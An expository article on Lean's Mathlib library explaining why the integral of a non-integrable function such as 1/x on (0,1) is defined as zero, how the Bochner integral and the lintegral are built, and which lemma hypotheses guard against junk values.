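# Integrals of non-integrable functions in Lean's Mathlib: the default value zero and its effect on formal statements

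## What does it mean for an integral to have a value in Lean?

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checks the proofs. Most mathematics in Lean builds on Mathlib, a large community-maintained library. Mathlib assigns a value to the integral of every function, and that value is zero if the integral diverges or does not exist in ordinary analysis. This convention introduces no contradiction, but a formula containing an integral can mean something different in Lean than in a textbook, so Lean can certify a proof of a statement nobody intended.

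### What Lean checks

A theorem in Lean consists of a formal statement and a proof. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati, 2025) explains that both are expressions in a single typed language: the statement is a type, the proof is a term, and checking the proof means checking that the term has that type. A small program called the kernel does this check. It goes through the finished term down to the axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or how much of it was automated, so a user who trusts the kernel does not need to trust the author.

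Mathlib supplies definitions and theorems for proofs in Lean. It covers much of the standard university mathematics curriculum, and human reviewers check each contribution before it is added. An integral in a Lean statement is almost always Mathlib's integral, so Mathlib's definition determines what it means.

Lean's kernel certifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended mathematics. Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026), who had AI agents write a Lean library for a branch of applied mathematics, make this distinction in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*. Someone who knows what each symbol means has to read the statement to check that it is the intended one. When a checked proof earns something, such as academic credit, a point on a benchmark or a reward in the training of an AI model, it earns it for the statement as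 written. A proof of a statement made easier by mistake therefore earns as much as a proof of the intended one.

### Total functions and division by zero

Every function in Lean is total, meaning it returns a value for every input of its type. Division of real numbers takes two real numbers and returns a real number, so 1/0 must be a real number too and can't be "undefined". Mathlib sets a/0 to 0 for every real number a.

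Giving 0⁻¹ a value does not make it possible to prove that 1 = 0. The axioms for the real numbers require b · b⁻¹ = 1 only when b ≠ 0. They put no condition on 0⁻¹, so a library can assign it a value. The theorem that (a/b) · b = a still assumes b ≠ 0, and anyone who wants to use it has to prove that assumption first. Wayne points out in *divide by zero* that many theorem provers use the same convention and that it is consistent.

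Mathlib's users call such a value a junk value, the value a total function returns where ordinary mathematics leaves the expression undefined. Newcomers often dislike the idea. Boldt (2025), in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, reported "intense pain in my heart" on learning from a Lean textbook that division by zero and the integral of a non-integrable function are both zero. Boldt worried that somebody might divide by zero deep inside a long proof without noticing, and that Lean would accept the proof. Bhavik Mehta replied that Lean would not accept an incorrect proof, but that it could accept "a correct proof of a dubious statement". The familiar trick proofs of 1 = 0 fail because they need a theorem about division that does not apply.

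A junk value in one definition can also produce junk values in definitions that depend on it. In the same thread, James Hanson gave the example of the Riemann zeta function, which has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics because it tends to infinity there. Mathlib's definition of the function relies on the convention 1/0 = 0 at that point, so ζ(1) is ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. A reader has to know the definition to recognize this number as junk.

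The integral is a function too. It takes a function as input, say from the real numbers to the real numbers, and returns a number. Since it is total, it returns a number for every input function, integrable or not.

### The integral on paper

Which functions are badly behaved depends on the definition of the integral. The standard definition in modern analysis is Lebesgue's.

Suppose first that f is never negative, and let g be a function that never exceeds f and takes only finitely many values, like a staircase. The integral of g is the sum of its values, each multiplied by the length of the set where g takes it. The integral of f is the least upper bound of the integrals of all such g. This bound always exists if ∞ is allowed.

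A function that changes sign splits into a positive part, f⁺ = max(f, 0), and a negative part, f⁻ = max(−f, 0). Neither part is ever negative, f = f⁺ − f⁻, and the integral is

∫ f = ∫ f⁺ − ∫ f⁻.

For f(x) = x between −1 and 2, the positive part integrates to 2 and the negative part to ½, so the integral is 2 − ½ = 3/2. In general, if either term is infinite, the difference is not a real number, and if both are, it is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

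Analysts exclude these cases by requiring f to be integrable, which means that f is measurable and the integral of its absolute value |f| is finite. Since |f| = f⁺ + f⁻, the integrals of f⁺ and f⁻ are then both finite, and their difference is well defined. A function f is measurable if, for every number c, the theory assigns a length to the set where f exceeds c. Continuous functions are measurable, and so are limits of sequences of measurable functions. Non-measurable functions exist, but they rarely come up by accident, and the usual constructions need the axiom of choice. Mathlib's *Integrable functions* page defines a predicate, `Integrable f μ`, that combines the same two requirements, where μ is the measure, the rule that assigns sizes to sets.

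The running example is the function 1/x on the interval (0,1). It is continuous there, hence measurable, and it is positive, so it equals its absolute value. Its integral is infinite, which we can see by fitting rectangles under the graph. The function is at least 1 between ½ and 1, at least 2 between ¼ and ½, at least 4 between ⅛ and ¼, and so on. This gives infinitely many rectangles, each with area ½, so 1/x is not integrable on (0,1).

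Cutting off a small piece near zero shows the same fact. For ε between 0 and 1, the integral of 1/x from ε to 1 is −log ε, which grows without bound as ε approaches 0. It is about 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and about 230 for ε = 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Calculus courses define an improper integral as a limit: one integrates over a part of the domain where the ordinary integral exists, then lets that part grow to fill the whole domain. For 1/√x on (0,1), the integral from ε to 1 is 2 − 2√ε, which tends to 2 as ε tends to 0. This function is also Lebesgue integrable, with the same value, although it is unbounded near zero. For 1/x on the same interval, the integral from ε to 1 has no finite limit, and the function is not Lebesgue integrable.

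A function can have an improper integral without being Lebesgue integrable if its positive and negative areas cancel. The integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to R tends to π/2 as R grows, so the improper integral over the half-line exists. But the integral of |sin(x)/x| over the half-line is infinite, so the function is not integrable there. The limit exists only because we add the positive and negative areas from left to right. Lebesgue's definition uses the total positive area and the total negative area separately, and both are infinite. If a function is integrable, the two notions agree, since Mathlib's *Links between an integral and its "improper" version* page includes the theorem that its integrals over suitable growing sets tend to its integral over the whole domain.

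### Reading an integral in Lean

Mathlib's main integral is the Bochner integral, which generalizes the Lebesgue integral to functions with values in a complete normed space. For real-valued functions the two agree, and that case is enough to understand most of what follows. Mathlib has several notations for the Bochner integral, all using the ordinary integral sign. A separate integral, the lintegral, is written with a small raised minus after the sign and accepts only functions with values in [0, ∞].

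| Notation | Reading | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `∫ x, f x ∂μ` | integral of f over its whole domain, with respect to the measure μ | a real number, if f is real-valued |
| `∫ x, f x` | the same with the standard measure, which on the real line is length | a real number |
| `∫ x in s, f x` | integral of f over the set s | a real number |
| `∫ x in a..b, f x` | integral of f from a to b | a real number |
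| `∫⁻ x, f x` | lintegral of a function f with values in [0, ∞] | a number in [0, ∞], possibly ∞ |

The form with two dots is the interval integral, which Mathlib's *Integral over an interval* page defines as the integral over the points x with a < x ≤ b, minus the integral over the points with b < x ≤ a. At least one of these sets is always empty, so the formula gives the usual integral when a ≤ b, and swapping the endpoints changes the sign.

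A theorem about integrals usually has hypotheses, and in Lean they stand in the statement next to the variables. Here is the calculation for the running example, with the proof left out:

```lean
theorem integral_from_eps (ε : ℝ) (hε : 0 < ε) :
    (∫ x in ε..1, 1 / x) = -Real.log ε
```

The variable ε and its type, the real numbers, follow the theorem's name. The hypothesis `(hε : 0 < ε)` comes next, where `hε` names a proof that ε is positive. The conclusion follows the last colon. To apply the theorem to a particular number, a user must supply a proof that it is positive. This is easy for ε = 0.01, but no such proof exists for ε = 0, so the theorem gives no information about that case.

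The theorem is a special case of a formula in *Integration and Measure Theory*, a textbook chapter by the Lean community. The formula gives log(b/a) as the integral of 1/x from a to b, provided that 0 is not in the closed interval between a and b. A calculus book may leave readers to infer that condition, but in Lean it has to be written out. Without it, the statement also covers intervals that contain zero, and Lean processes it just as readily.

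On paper, a mathematician who writes ∫ f in a theorem normally implies that the integral exists. In Lean, the expression `∫ x, f x` is legitimate for every f, so anyone who wants to require integrability must state it explicitly, typically with a hypothesis such as `(hf : Integrable f μ)`. The textbook chapter presents this as a deliberate choice that keeps assumptions out of the notation, and adds that most lemmas about integrals include an integrability assumption. Two statements can therefore contain the same formula but differ in substance because only one has the hypothesis `hf`.

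The remaining case is ε = 0, where the integral runs from 0 to 1. In December 2021, Kudryashov asked on the forum whether Mathlib lacked theorems showing that a given function is not integrable, with 1/x on an interval containing zero as the example (*not integrable*, 2021). Mathlib now has a theorem for this example. According to its *Non-integrable functions* page, 1/x is integrable from a to b exactly when a = b or zero lies outside the closed interval between them. Neither condition holds from 0 to 1, so 1/x is not integrable there.

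The expression

```lean
∫ x in (0:ℝ)..1, 1 / x
```

is nevertheless well formed, and it denotes a real number. It cannot denote ∞, which is not a real number. Lavino (2024), in *Bochner integral*, put this very question to the forum, and the mathematician Sébastien Gouëzel answered that the Bochner integral of a real function is real by definition; only the separate integral for functions with values in [0, ∞] can be infinite. The real number in question is 0, and a user can prove in Lean that the expression equals 0.

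This integral is 0 because Mathlib assigns the value 0 to the integral of any function that is not integrable. The function is positive at every point of the interval, and its integral from ε to 1 grows without bound as ε approaches 0, but at ε = 0 Lean gives the value 0. Division by zero does not cause this, because the interval integral from 0 to 1 excludes the left endpoint, where 1/0 would appear. Even if the endpoint were included, a single point has length zero and cannot affect an integral.

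## How does Mathlib's integral arrive at zero?

The zero comes straight from the definition of the integral. Let f be a function from a space with a measure μ into a real normed space E, which is a vector space over the real numbers where every vector has a length, its norm. In a first calculus course E is the real line and the norm is the absolute value. Mathlib defines the integral of f by two nested conditions:

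```lean
integral μ f =
  if hE : CompleteSpace E then
    if h : Integrable f μ then L1.integral (Integrable.toL1 f h)
    else 0
  else 0
```

`CompleteSpace E` holds if every sequence in E whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in E. The real numbers, the complex numbers and ℝⁿ are all complete. `Integrable f μ` is integrability as defined above, with the norm of f in place of its absolute value. When both conditions hold, the value is an integral that Mathlib constructs separately on L¹, the space of integrable functions. Otherwise it is the zero vector of E, which is the number 0 for real-valued functions.

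Lean does not run these lines as a program. No algorithm can decide for an arbitrary f whether it is integrable, and Mathlib marks the definition `noncomputable`. To know which branch applies, one has to prove that f is integrable or prove that it is not. In the second condition, `h` is a proof that f is integrable, and `Integrable.toL1` takes that proof as an input. No such proof exists for 1/x on (0,1), so the expression `L1.integral (Integrable.toL1 f h)` can't be formed for this function, and `else 0` supplies the value instead.

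### How Mathlib integrates an integrable function

In L¹, two functions count as the same element if they differ only on a set of measure zero. The distance between f and g is the integral of ‖f − g‖. Mathlib builds the integral on this space in four steps:

1. If a function has the constant value v on a set s and is zero elsewhere, its integral is μ(s) · v.
2. A simple function takes only finitely many values, like the staircases in Lebesgue's definition, and its integral is the same weighted sum.
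3. On the integrable simple functions, this integral is linear and continuous. The integrals of two such functions differ by at most the distance between the functions.
4. Every function in L¹ has integrable simple functions arbitrarily close to it. Mathlib therefore extends the integral to all of L¹ by continuity.

Take f(x) = x on (0,1), and let sₙ(x) be x rounded down to a multiple of 1/n. Then sₙ is a simple function at distance at most 1/n from f, and its integral is (n − 1)/(2n). This is 0.45 for n = 10 and 0.4995 for n = 1000. The limit as n grows is ½, which is the integral of f.

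The extension requires the target space E to be complete. If simple functions s₁, s₂, … approach f, their integrals get arbitrarily close to one another, but only completeness guarantees that they have a limit in E.

The same construction fails for 1/x on (0,1) because every integrable simple function is infinitely far from it. If an integrable simple function s were at a finite distance from 1/x, the integral of 1/x would be at most that distance plus the integral of |s|, and so would be finite, but it is infinite. Replacing 1/x with 0 on (0,ε] does not help. The resulting function approaches 1/x at every point as ε shrinks to 0, but the removed part has an infinite integral for every ε.

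### Three routes to zero

Mathlib has a lemma for each way of ending up in an `else` branch. All three conclude that the integral is 0.

| Lemma | What the user has to prove first |
|---|---|
| `integral_undef` | f is not integrable |
| `integral_non_aestronglyMeasurable` | f is not almost everywhere strongly measurable |
| `integral_of_not_completeSpace` | the target space E is not complete |

Mathlib's integral usually defaults to zero because the integral of the function's norm is infinite, as it is for 1/x on (0,1). The lemma `integral_undef` states that the integral of any non-integrable function is zero, so it also covers functions that aren't measurable.

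**Failure of measurability.** `Integrable` requires a function f to be "almost everywhere strongly measurable", meaning that f equals a pointwise limit of simple functions outside a set of measure zero. Some condition like this is necessary because the construction on L¹ approximates f by simple functions. A function can fail this condition even if all its values lie between 0 and 1, so the default value zero does not always indicate an infinite integral.

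Mathlib's integral is zero whenever **the target space is incomplete**, even if the function is integrable. For example, let E be the space of polynomials in t, where the norm of a polynomial is its largest absolute value for t between 0 and 1. E is not complete, because the polynomials 1, 1 + t, 1 + t + t²/2, … get arbitrarily close to one another in this norm but converge to eᵗ, which is not a polynomial. Let f be constant on each of the intervals (½,1], (¼,½], (⅛,¼], …, with the constants chosen so that the intervals contribute 1, t, t²/2, t³/6, … to the integral. The norms of these contributions add up to e, so f is integrable, but its integral would have to be eᵗ, which is not in E.

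Mathlib's condition, however, applies to the whole space rather than the particular function. The integral of the function on (0,1] whose value at every point is the polynomial t should be t, and Mathlib's integral for simple functions does give t. Mathlib's Bochner integral gives 0, because E is not complete. The theorem that the two integrals agree, `SimpleFunc.integral_eq_integral`, therefore assumes completeness. This case never arises for real, complex or ℝⁿ-valued functions, but a theorem about an arbitrary normed space E includes it unless `CompleteSpace E` is a hypothesis.

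Mathlib applies the same two conditions to integrals against a vector measure, which assigns vectors rather than numbers to sets. The Mathlib page *Integral of vector-valued function against vector measure* gives an example where the integral is set to zero even though a sensible value exists. Its measure assigns to each one-point set {n}, for n = 0, 1, 2, …, the sequence with 1/(n + 1) in position n and zeros elsewhere. In any order, these vectors sum to the sequence 1, ½, ⅓, …, which is therefore the natural integral of the constant function 1. But the vectors have lengths 1, ½, ⅓, …, which add up to infinity, so the constant 1 is not integrable in Mathlib's sense and its integral is the zero sequence.

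An integral in Lean can thus be 0 for several reasons. One is that the function is integrable and its integral is 0, as with x from −1 to 1. If the integral is not 0, the function must be integrable, by the lemma `Integrable.of_integral_ne_zero`.

Users rarely see the nested conditions because Mathlib marks the definition `irreducible`, which by default stops Lean from unfolding it when comparing two expressions. A proof that some integral is 0 therefore cites one of the lemmas in the table, and anyone who needs the conditions can recover them with the lemma `integral_def`. Mathlib's documentation recommends proving new results about all integrable functions by following the construction, which means checking the claim for simple functions, showing that it is preserved under limits in L¹, and concluding that it holds on the whole space. Mathlib uses this method to prove that the Bochner integral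 of an integrable real function is the integral of its positive part minus the integral of its negative part, which is Lebesgue's formula.

Mathlib's lemma names change over time. The Lean community's textbook still uses `set_integral_const` for a lemma that Mathlib now lists as `setIntegral_const`, and in June 2026 Mathlib renamed several lemmas about integrals over differences of sets.

### Integrals over sets

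In Mathlib, an integral over a set s is an integral over the whole space against a restricted measure. According to the *Set integral* page, `∫ x in s, f x ∂μ` is notation for `∫ x, f x ∂(μ.restrict s)`. The measure `μ.restrict s` assigns to each measurable set t the μ-measure of t ∩ s.

Because set integrals are only notation for integrals against the restricted measure, every lemma about the Bochner integral applies to them without a separate proof, including the three that give zero. The relevant condition is then integrability against the restricted measure, which Mathlib abbreviates as `IntegrableOn f s μ`. The values of f outside s have no effect. For example, 1/x is not integrable on the real line, but its integral over (1,2] still has the correct value, log 2, or about 0.69.

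### Integrals between two endpoints

The interval integral consists of two set integrals:

∫ from a to b of f = ∫ over (a,b] of f − ∫ over (b,a] of f.

The documentation of Mathlib's file on interval integrals opens with an informal description in two cases, one for a ≤ b and one for b ≤ a. Massot (2020), in *Interval integral module docstring*, asked the file's author, Yury Kudryashov, about the mismatch with the actual definition. Kudryashov replied that the two cases could not serve as a definition in Lean because both apply when a = b. The actual definition, a difference of two set integrals, needs no cases. According to Mathlib, it also allows some properties to be transferred from set integrals without treating a ≤ b and b ≤ a separately.

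Swapping a and b swaps the two terms of the difference, so the sign changes. For f(x) = x, the integral from 1 to 3 is 4 − 0 = 4, and the integral from 3 to 1 is 0 − 4 = −4. The lemma for this rule, `intervalIntegral.integral_symm`, holds for every f, with no integrability hypothesis. If f is not integrable between the endpoints, both integrals are 0, so the rule still holds.

The corresponding condition on f is `IntervalIntegrable f μ a b`, which requires f to be integrable on (a,b] and on (b,a]. At least one of these intervals is always empty and imposes no restriction. If the condition fails, the integral is 0 by the lemma `intervalIntegral.integral_undef`.

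A function's behavior near a single point can make it non-integrable on a whole interval. By a theorem on Mathlib's *Functions integrable on a set and at a filter* page, a function is integrable on a union of two sets exactly when it is integrable on both. Since 1/x is not integrable on (0,1], it is not integrable on (0,2] either, so Mathlib's integral of 1/x from 0 to 2 is 0. The integral from 1 to 2 is log 2 on its own, but it does not contribute to this result because the definition requires integrability on the whole interval and does not add up integrals over the parts where the function is integrable.

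By a general criterion in Mathlib, a function f is not integrable on any interval of positive length that contains a point c, even as an endpoint, if f grows at least as fast as 1/(x − c) near c, up to a constant factor. For example, 1/(x − 2)² is not integrable from 0 to 3, so its integral in Mathlib is 0. The area under the graph is infinite, and incorrectly evaluating the antiderivative −1/(x − 2) at both ends would give −3/2.

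A function can grow to infinity and still be integrable, as 1/√x is on (0,1). In Kudryashov's forum thread, Gouëzel used this example to point out that a criterion for non-integrability needs an assumption on the speed of growth. For powers of x, Mathlib's *Integrability of Special Functions* page states that xˢ is integrable on (0,t) if and only if s > −1. For such s, the integral of xˢ from 0 to 1 is 1/(s + 1), which grows without bound as s approaches −1. It is 2 for s = −0.5, 10 for s = −0.9 and 100 for s = −0.99. For every s ≤ −1, Mathlib's value is 0.

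Other definitions that contain an integral inherit the zero. Kudryashov asked about non-integrability because he wanted to prove that the integral of (z − w)ⁿ around a circle in the complex plane is 0 for every integer n other than −1, wherever the point w lies. He expressed integrals around a circle as interval integrals from 0 to 2π. If w lies on the circle and n < −1, the function is not integrable, and the equation holds because Mathlib's integral is 0 by default. The theorem therefore needs no hypothesis about the position of w, but to use the default in the proof, he first had to show that the function was not integrable.

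### Three values worked out

Mathlib defines the integral of 1/x from 0 to 1 as the integral over (0,1] minus the integral over (1,0]. The second integral is 0 in the ordinary sense because (1,0] is empty. For the first, the definition of the Bochner integral has two conditions: the target space must be complete and the function must be integrable. ℝ is complete, but 1/x is not integrable on (0,1], so the definition gives 0. The result is 0 − 0 = 0.

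A proof in Lean can skip most of this:

1. Rewrite 1/x as x⁻¹, the form in which Mathlib states its integrability criterion.
2. Apply `intervalIntegral.integral_undef`. It remains to prove that x⁻¹ is not interval integrable from 0 to 1.
3. Apply `intervalIntegrable_inv_iff`. If x⁻¹ were interval integrable, then either 0 = 1 or the number 0 would lie outside the closed interval [0,1]. Both are false.

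The mathematical work is in the criterion, which Mathlib derives from a theorem about derivatives, applied here to the logarithm.

In Mathlib, the integral of the constant function 1 over the real line is written `∫ x : ℝ, (1 : ℝ)`. The function is simple and therefore measurable, but the integral of its absolute value is the length of the real line, which is infinite. The function is not integrable, so Mathlib defines its Bochner integral as 0.

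The textbook uses constant functions to show how Mathlib's conventions interact. The integral of a constant c is normally c times the measure of the domain. The real line has measure ∞, which Mathlib converts to the real number 0, so for the constant 1 the formula gives 0 · 1 = 0. Mathlib also assigns this integral the default value 0 because the function is not integrable, so the formula for constants holds even when the measure is infinite.

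The integral of 1 from −R to R is 2R, but in Mathlib the integral of 1 over the whole real line is 0. An author who means to integrate 1 over the unit interval but forgets to write the interval therefore gets 0 instead of 1. Lean gives no error, because both expressions are well formed.

**The indicator of a non-measurable set.** The indicator of a set is the function that equals 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere. Vitali's 1905 construction of a non-measurable set is the oldest and simplest, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Non-measurable set*. Two real numbers belong to the same group exactly when their difference is rational, and the set V contains exactly one number from each group, chosen between 0 and 1.

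The Lean-checked text *Failure of Additivity* proves that every measurable subset of such a set V has measure zero, but that V itself does not. If we shift V by every rational number between −1 and 1, the copies cover the interval from 0 to 1. There are only countably many copies, so if V had measure zero, the interval would too.

It follows that the indicator of V is not almost everywhere strongly measurable. Suppose it agreed with a measurable function g outside some set N of measure zero, which we can take to be measurable. The points outside N where g exceeds ½ would form a measurable subset of V, which would have measure zero. Every other point of V lies in N, so V would have measure zero, which is false.

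The integral of the indicator is 0 by the lemma `integral_non_aestronglyMeasurable`. The function never exceeds 1 and is zero outside the unit interval, so no infinite value is involved.

The set integral `∫ x in V, (1 : ℝ)` is positive, even though the integral of V's indicator is 0. Its integrand is the constant 1, which is measurable, and V enters only through the restricted measure. By the lemma `setIntegral_one_eq_measureReal`, the integral of 1 over any set of real numbers, measurable or not, equals the measure of that set, converted to a real number. Mathlib assigns every set, including non-measurable ones, a measure equal to the greatest lower bound of the measures of the measurable sets that contain it. For V this is a positive number, at most 1. On paper, integrating the indicator of a set and integrating 1 over the set are two ways to write the same quantity. In Mathlib they agree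 for measurable sets, and the lemma for indicators, `integral_indicator_one`, assumes measurability.

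## What does the integral with values up to infinity return instead?

The lintegral of 1/x on (0,1) is ∞. Its definition has no `else` branch. Hansen (2023), in *Unpacking the definition Lebesgue integral*, asked the Lean forum how to read it:

```lean
lintegral μ f = ⨆ (g : α →ₛ ℝ≥0∞) (_ : ⇑g ≤ f), g.lintegral μ
```

Here `ℝ≥0∞` is Lean's notation for [0, ∞], and α is the domain of f. The arrow with the small s marks a simple function, which must take each of its values on a measurable set, and ⨆ means supremum, or least upper bound. The lintegral of f is therefore the supremum of the integrals of all simple functions g with g ≤ f everywhere, which is Lebesgue's definition for nonnegative functions. The underscore stands for a proof that g ≤ f. If g exceeds f somewhere, no such proof exists, so the inner supremum is taken over the empty set and equals 0, the smallest element of [0, ∞]. Such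 a g therefore doesn't affect the result.

Every subset of [0, ∞] has a supremum in [0, ∞], so the formula gives a value for every f. For 1/x on (0,1), the first n rectangles fitted under the graph earlier form a simple function below 1/x with integral n/2. These integrals have no finite upper bound, so the supremum is ∞. The constant function 1 on the real line is already simple, and its lintegral is the length of the line, which is also ∞. Mathlib's Bochner integral is 0 in both cases.

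The type [0, ∞] still needs conventions of its own. Mathlib's *Extended non-negative reals* sets 0 · ∞ = 0, so if a simple function is zero outside a bounded interval, the infinitely long region outside adds nothing to its lintegral. It also defines a − b as the smallest d with a ≤ d + b, which makes ∞ − ∞ = 0. The lintegral of 1 over the negative half-line is ∞, but subtracting the lintegral over the rest of the line from the total gives ∞ − ∞ = 0. Mathlib's lemma for complements, `setLintegral_compl`, therefore assumes that the lintegral being subtracted is finite.

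### Functions that are not measurable

The lintegral is also defined for non-measurable functions, but it approximates them only from below. According to Mathlib's *Lower Lebesgue integral for ℝ≥0∞-valued functions*, every f has a measurable function g ≤ f with the same lintegral, so the amount by which f exceeds g adds nothing to the integral.

The Vitali set V from above lies in [0,1) and has indicator function 1_V. A simple function below 1_V can be positive only on a measurable subset of V, and every such subset has measure zero, so the lintegral of 1_V is 0. In general, the lintegral of a set's indicator is the set's inner measure, the supremum of the measures of its measurable subsets. Mathlib's measure of V is its outer measure, the infimum of the measures of the measurable sets containing V. This value, which we call m, is positive, as noted above.

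Now let W be the rest of the interval, [0,1) without V. If A is a measurable subset of W, then [0,1) without A is a measurable set containing V, so it has measure at least m, and A has measure at most 1 − m. The lintegral of 1_W is exactly 1 − m, because some measurable set containing V has measure m. The two indicators add up to 1 at every point of the interval, but their lintegrals add up to

0 + (1 − m) < 1.

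Additivity fails here because neither function is measurable. The lintegral of f + k is always at least the sum of the lintegrals of f and k, because if g and h are simple functions below f and k, then g + h is a simple function below f + k. For the reverse inequality, Mathlib's *Monotone convergence theorem and addition of Lebesgue integrals* requires only one of the two functions to be measurable. Suppose f is measurable, and let s be a simple function below f + k. The part of s that exceeds f is then a measurable function below k, so the integral of s is at most the lintegral of f plus the lintegral of k.

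Mathlib's documentation comment for this lemma describes f as "integrable", but the formal hypothesis is `Measurable f`, and the lemma also holds for functions with an infinite lintegral.

The main laws of the lintegral divide as follows:

| Law | Lemma | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| if f ≤ g, then ∫⁻ f ≤ ∫⁻ g | `lintegral_mono` | none |
| ∫⁻ f + ∫⁻ g ≤ ∫⁻ (f + g) | `le_lintegral_add` | none |
| ∫⁻ (f + g) = ∫⁻ f + ∫⁻ g | `lintegral_add_left` | f measurable |
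| ∫⁻ c · f = c · ∫⁻ f | `lintegral_const_mul'` | c finite |
| the same, with c = ∞ allowed | `lintegral_const_mul` | f measurable |
| ∫⁻ of the supremum of an increasing sequence fₙ = supremum of ∫⁻ fₙ | `lintegral_iSup` | every fₙ measurable |
| ∫⁻ f = 0 exactly when f = 0 almost everywhere | `lintegral_eq_zero_iff` | f measurable |
| ∫⁻ of the indicator of s = measure of s | `lintegral_indicator_one` | s measurable |

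None of these laws assumes integrability. For most of the laws that require measurability, Mathlib also has a version that requires it only almost everywhere.

If a measurable function has a lintegral of 0, it vanishes almost everywhere. Without measurability this can fail, as it does for 1_V, the counterexample in Mathlib's documentation. A Bochner integral of 0 can also result from cancellation or from the default value.

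One function built from V shows why the laws for infinite constants and increasing sequences need their hypotheses. Let q₁, q₂, … be the rational numbers in [0,1), each listed once, and let Vₙ be V shifted right by qₙ, with 1 subtracted from any point that lands at 1 or beyond. Every point of [0,1) lies in exactly one Vₙ, so we can define f on [0,1) by setting it equal to 1/n on Vₙ.

A simple function below f has a smallest positive value, so it is positive only on a measurable set A inside the union of finitely many Vₙ. Infinitely many rational shifts of A, wrapped around in the same way, are pairwise disjoint. They all have the same measure and fit inside [0,1), so A has measure zero. The lintegral of f is therefore 0, even though f is positive at every point.

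The functions f, 2f, 3f, … also have lintegral 0, since a finite constant can be taken out of the integral. But they increase to ∞ at every point, and the lintegral of the constant ∞ over [0,1) is ∞, whereas both laws would give 0.

### Two conversions that lose information

The lintegral accepts only functions with values in [0, ∞], so a real-valued function has to be converted first. If the result is needed as a real number, it has to be converted back. Mathlib has a function for each direction:

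- `ENNReal.ofReal` sends a real number x to max(x, 0), so every negative number becomes 0.
- `ENNReal.toReal` leaves finite values unchanged and sends ∞ to 0.

In the words of Mathlib's documentation, they "take the value zero wherever they cannot be the identity".

In Lean, the lintegral of the running example is

```lean
∫⁻ x in Set.Ioo (0:ℝ) 1, ENNReal.ofReal (1 / x)
```

where `Set.Ioo` is the open interval. Its value is ∞, but putting `.toReal` after the whole expression turns it into 0, the value of the Bochner integral. The infinite value survives only as long as the formula stays in [0, ∞].

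The conversion into [0, ∞] can also change the integral of an integrable function. For f(x) = x between −1 and 2, `ENNReal.ofReal` replaces the negative values by 0, so the lintegral is 2 instead of 3/2. The lintegral of the absolute value gives the total area, 5/2. This is why Mathlib's definition of integrability uses the lintegral of the norm. If it used `ENNReal.ofReal (f x)` instead, the function −1/x on (0,1) would count as integrable, because its lintegral would be 0.

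The table compares the two integrals for five functions:

| Function f | ∫ f | ∫⁻ `ofReal` f | the lintegral after `toReal` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√x on (0,1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/x on (0,1) | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| x on (−1,2) | 3/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/x on (0,1) and −1 on [1,2) | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| 1 + 1_V on [0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Converting with `toReal` can also change the result of arithmetic. In [0, ∞], ∞ + 1 = ∞, which `toReal` converts to 0, but converting the terms first gives 0 + 1 = 1. The lemma `toReal_add`, documented in Mathlib's *Maps between real and extended non-negative real numbers*, therefore assumes that both terms are finite. Conversion can also reverse an inequality, since 5 is less than ∞, but ∞ becomes 0, which is less than 5.

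### Lemmas that link the two integrals

For a function that is never negative, Mathlib connects the two integrals by this lemma, shown here without its implicit arguments:

```lean
theorem integral_eq_lintegral_of_nonneg_ae
    (hf : 0 ≤ᵐ[μ] f) (hfm : AEStronglyMeasurable f μ) :
    ∫ a, f a ∂μ = (∫⁻ a, ENNReal.ofReal (f a) ∂μ).toReal
```

The first hypothesis is that f is nonnegative outside a set of measure zero, and the second is that f is almost everywhere strongly measurable. The lemma does not require integrability, because both sides are 0 when such a function is not integrable. The left side is 0 by `integral_undef`, and the right side is 0 because the lintegral is ∞, which `toReal` sends to 0. For 1/x on (0,1), the lemma reduces to 0 = 0.

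Without measurability, the Bochner integral and the lintegral of a nonnegative function can differ. The function 1 + 1_V on [0,1) is nonnegative but not measurable, so its Bochner integral is 0. Its lintegral is 1, because a measurable function below it can exceed 1 only on a set of measure zero.

Functions of either sign need the formula with positive and negative parts:

```lean
theorem integral_eq_lintegral_pos_part_sub_lintegral_neg_part
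    (hf : Integrable f μ) :
    ∫ a, f a ∂μ = (∫⁻ a, ENNReal.ofReal (f a) ∂μ).toReal
      - (∫⁻ a, ENNReal.ofReal (-f a) ∂μ).toReal
```

`ENNReal.ofReal (f a)` is the positive part of f, and `ENNReal.ofReal (-f a)` is the negative part. This lemma does assume integrability, and the formula can fail without it. For example, if f equals 1/x on (0,1) and −1 on [1,2), its positive part has lintegral ∞, which `toReal` turns into 0, and its negative part has lintegral 1. The right side is 0 − 1 = −1, but f is not integrable, so the left side is 0. If both parts have lintegral ∞, the formula happens to hold, because both sides are 0.

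Whether a lemma linking the two integrals needs integrability can also depend on the type in which its equation is stated. *A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3) in Lean 4* (Liu, Zhang and Zhi, 2025) quotes a second lemma for nonnegative functions, `ofReal_integral_eq_lintegral_ofReal`, which converts the Bochner integral to a value in [0, ∞] instead of converting the lintegral to a real number. For 1/x on (0,1), this equation would be 0 = ∞, so the lemma must assume that the function is integrable.

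### Computing with the lintegral first

Liu and colleagues used the lintegral for much of their proof about ζ(3), the sum of 1/n³ over all positive integers n, which is about 1.202. The proof starts from the integral of −log(xy)/(1 − xy) over the unit square, which equals 2ζ(3). The function is positive but unbounded. On paper, one expands 1/(1 − xy) into the series 1 + xy + (xy)² + …, integrates each term and adds the results. The term with exponent k contributes 2/(k + 1)³.

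With the Bochner integral, each exchange of a sum and an integral, or of two integrals, requires a proof of integrability or summability. Liu and colleagues write that with the lintegral these issues "do not arise at all". Measurability is still necessary, but it is easy to prove for functions built from polynomials and logarithms. The computation then shows that the lintegral is finite, and the linking lemma for nonnegative functions converts the value back to a real number.

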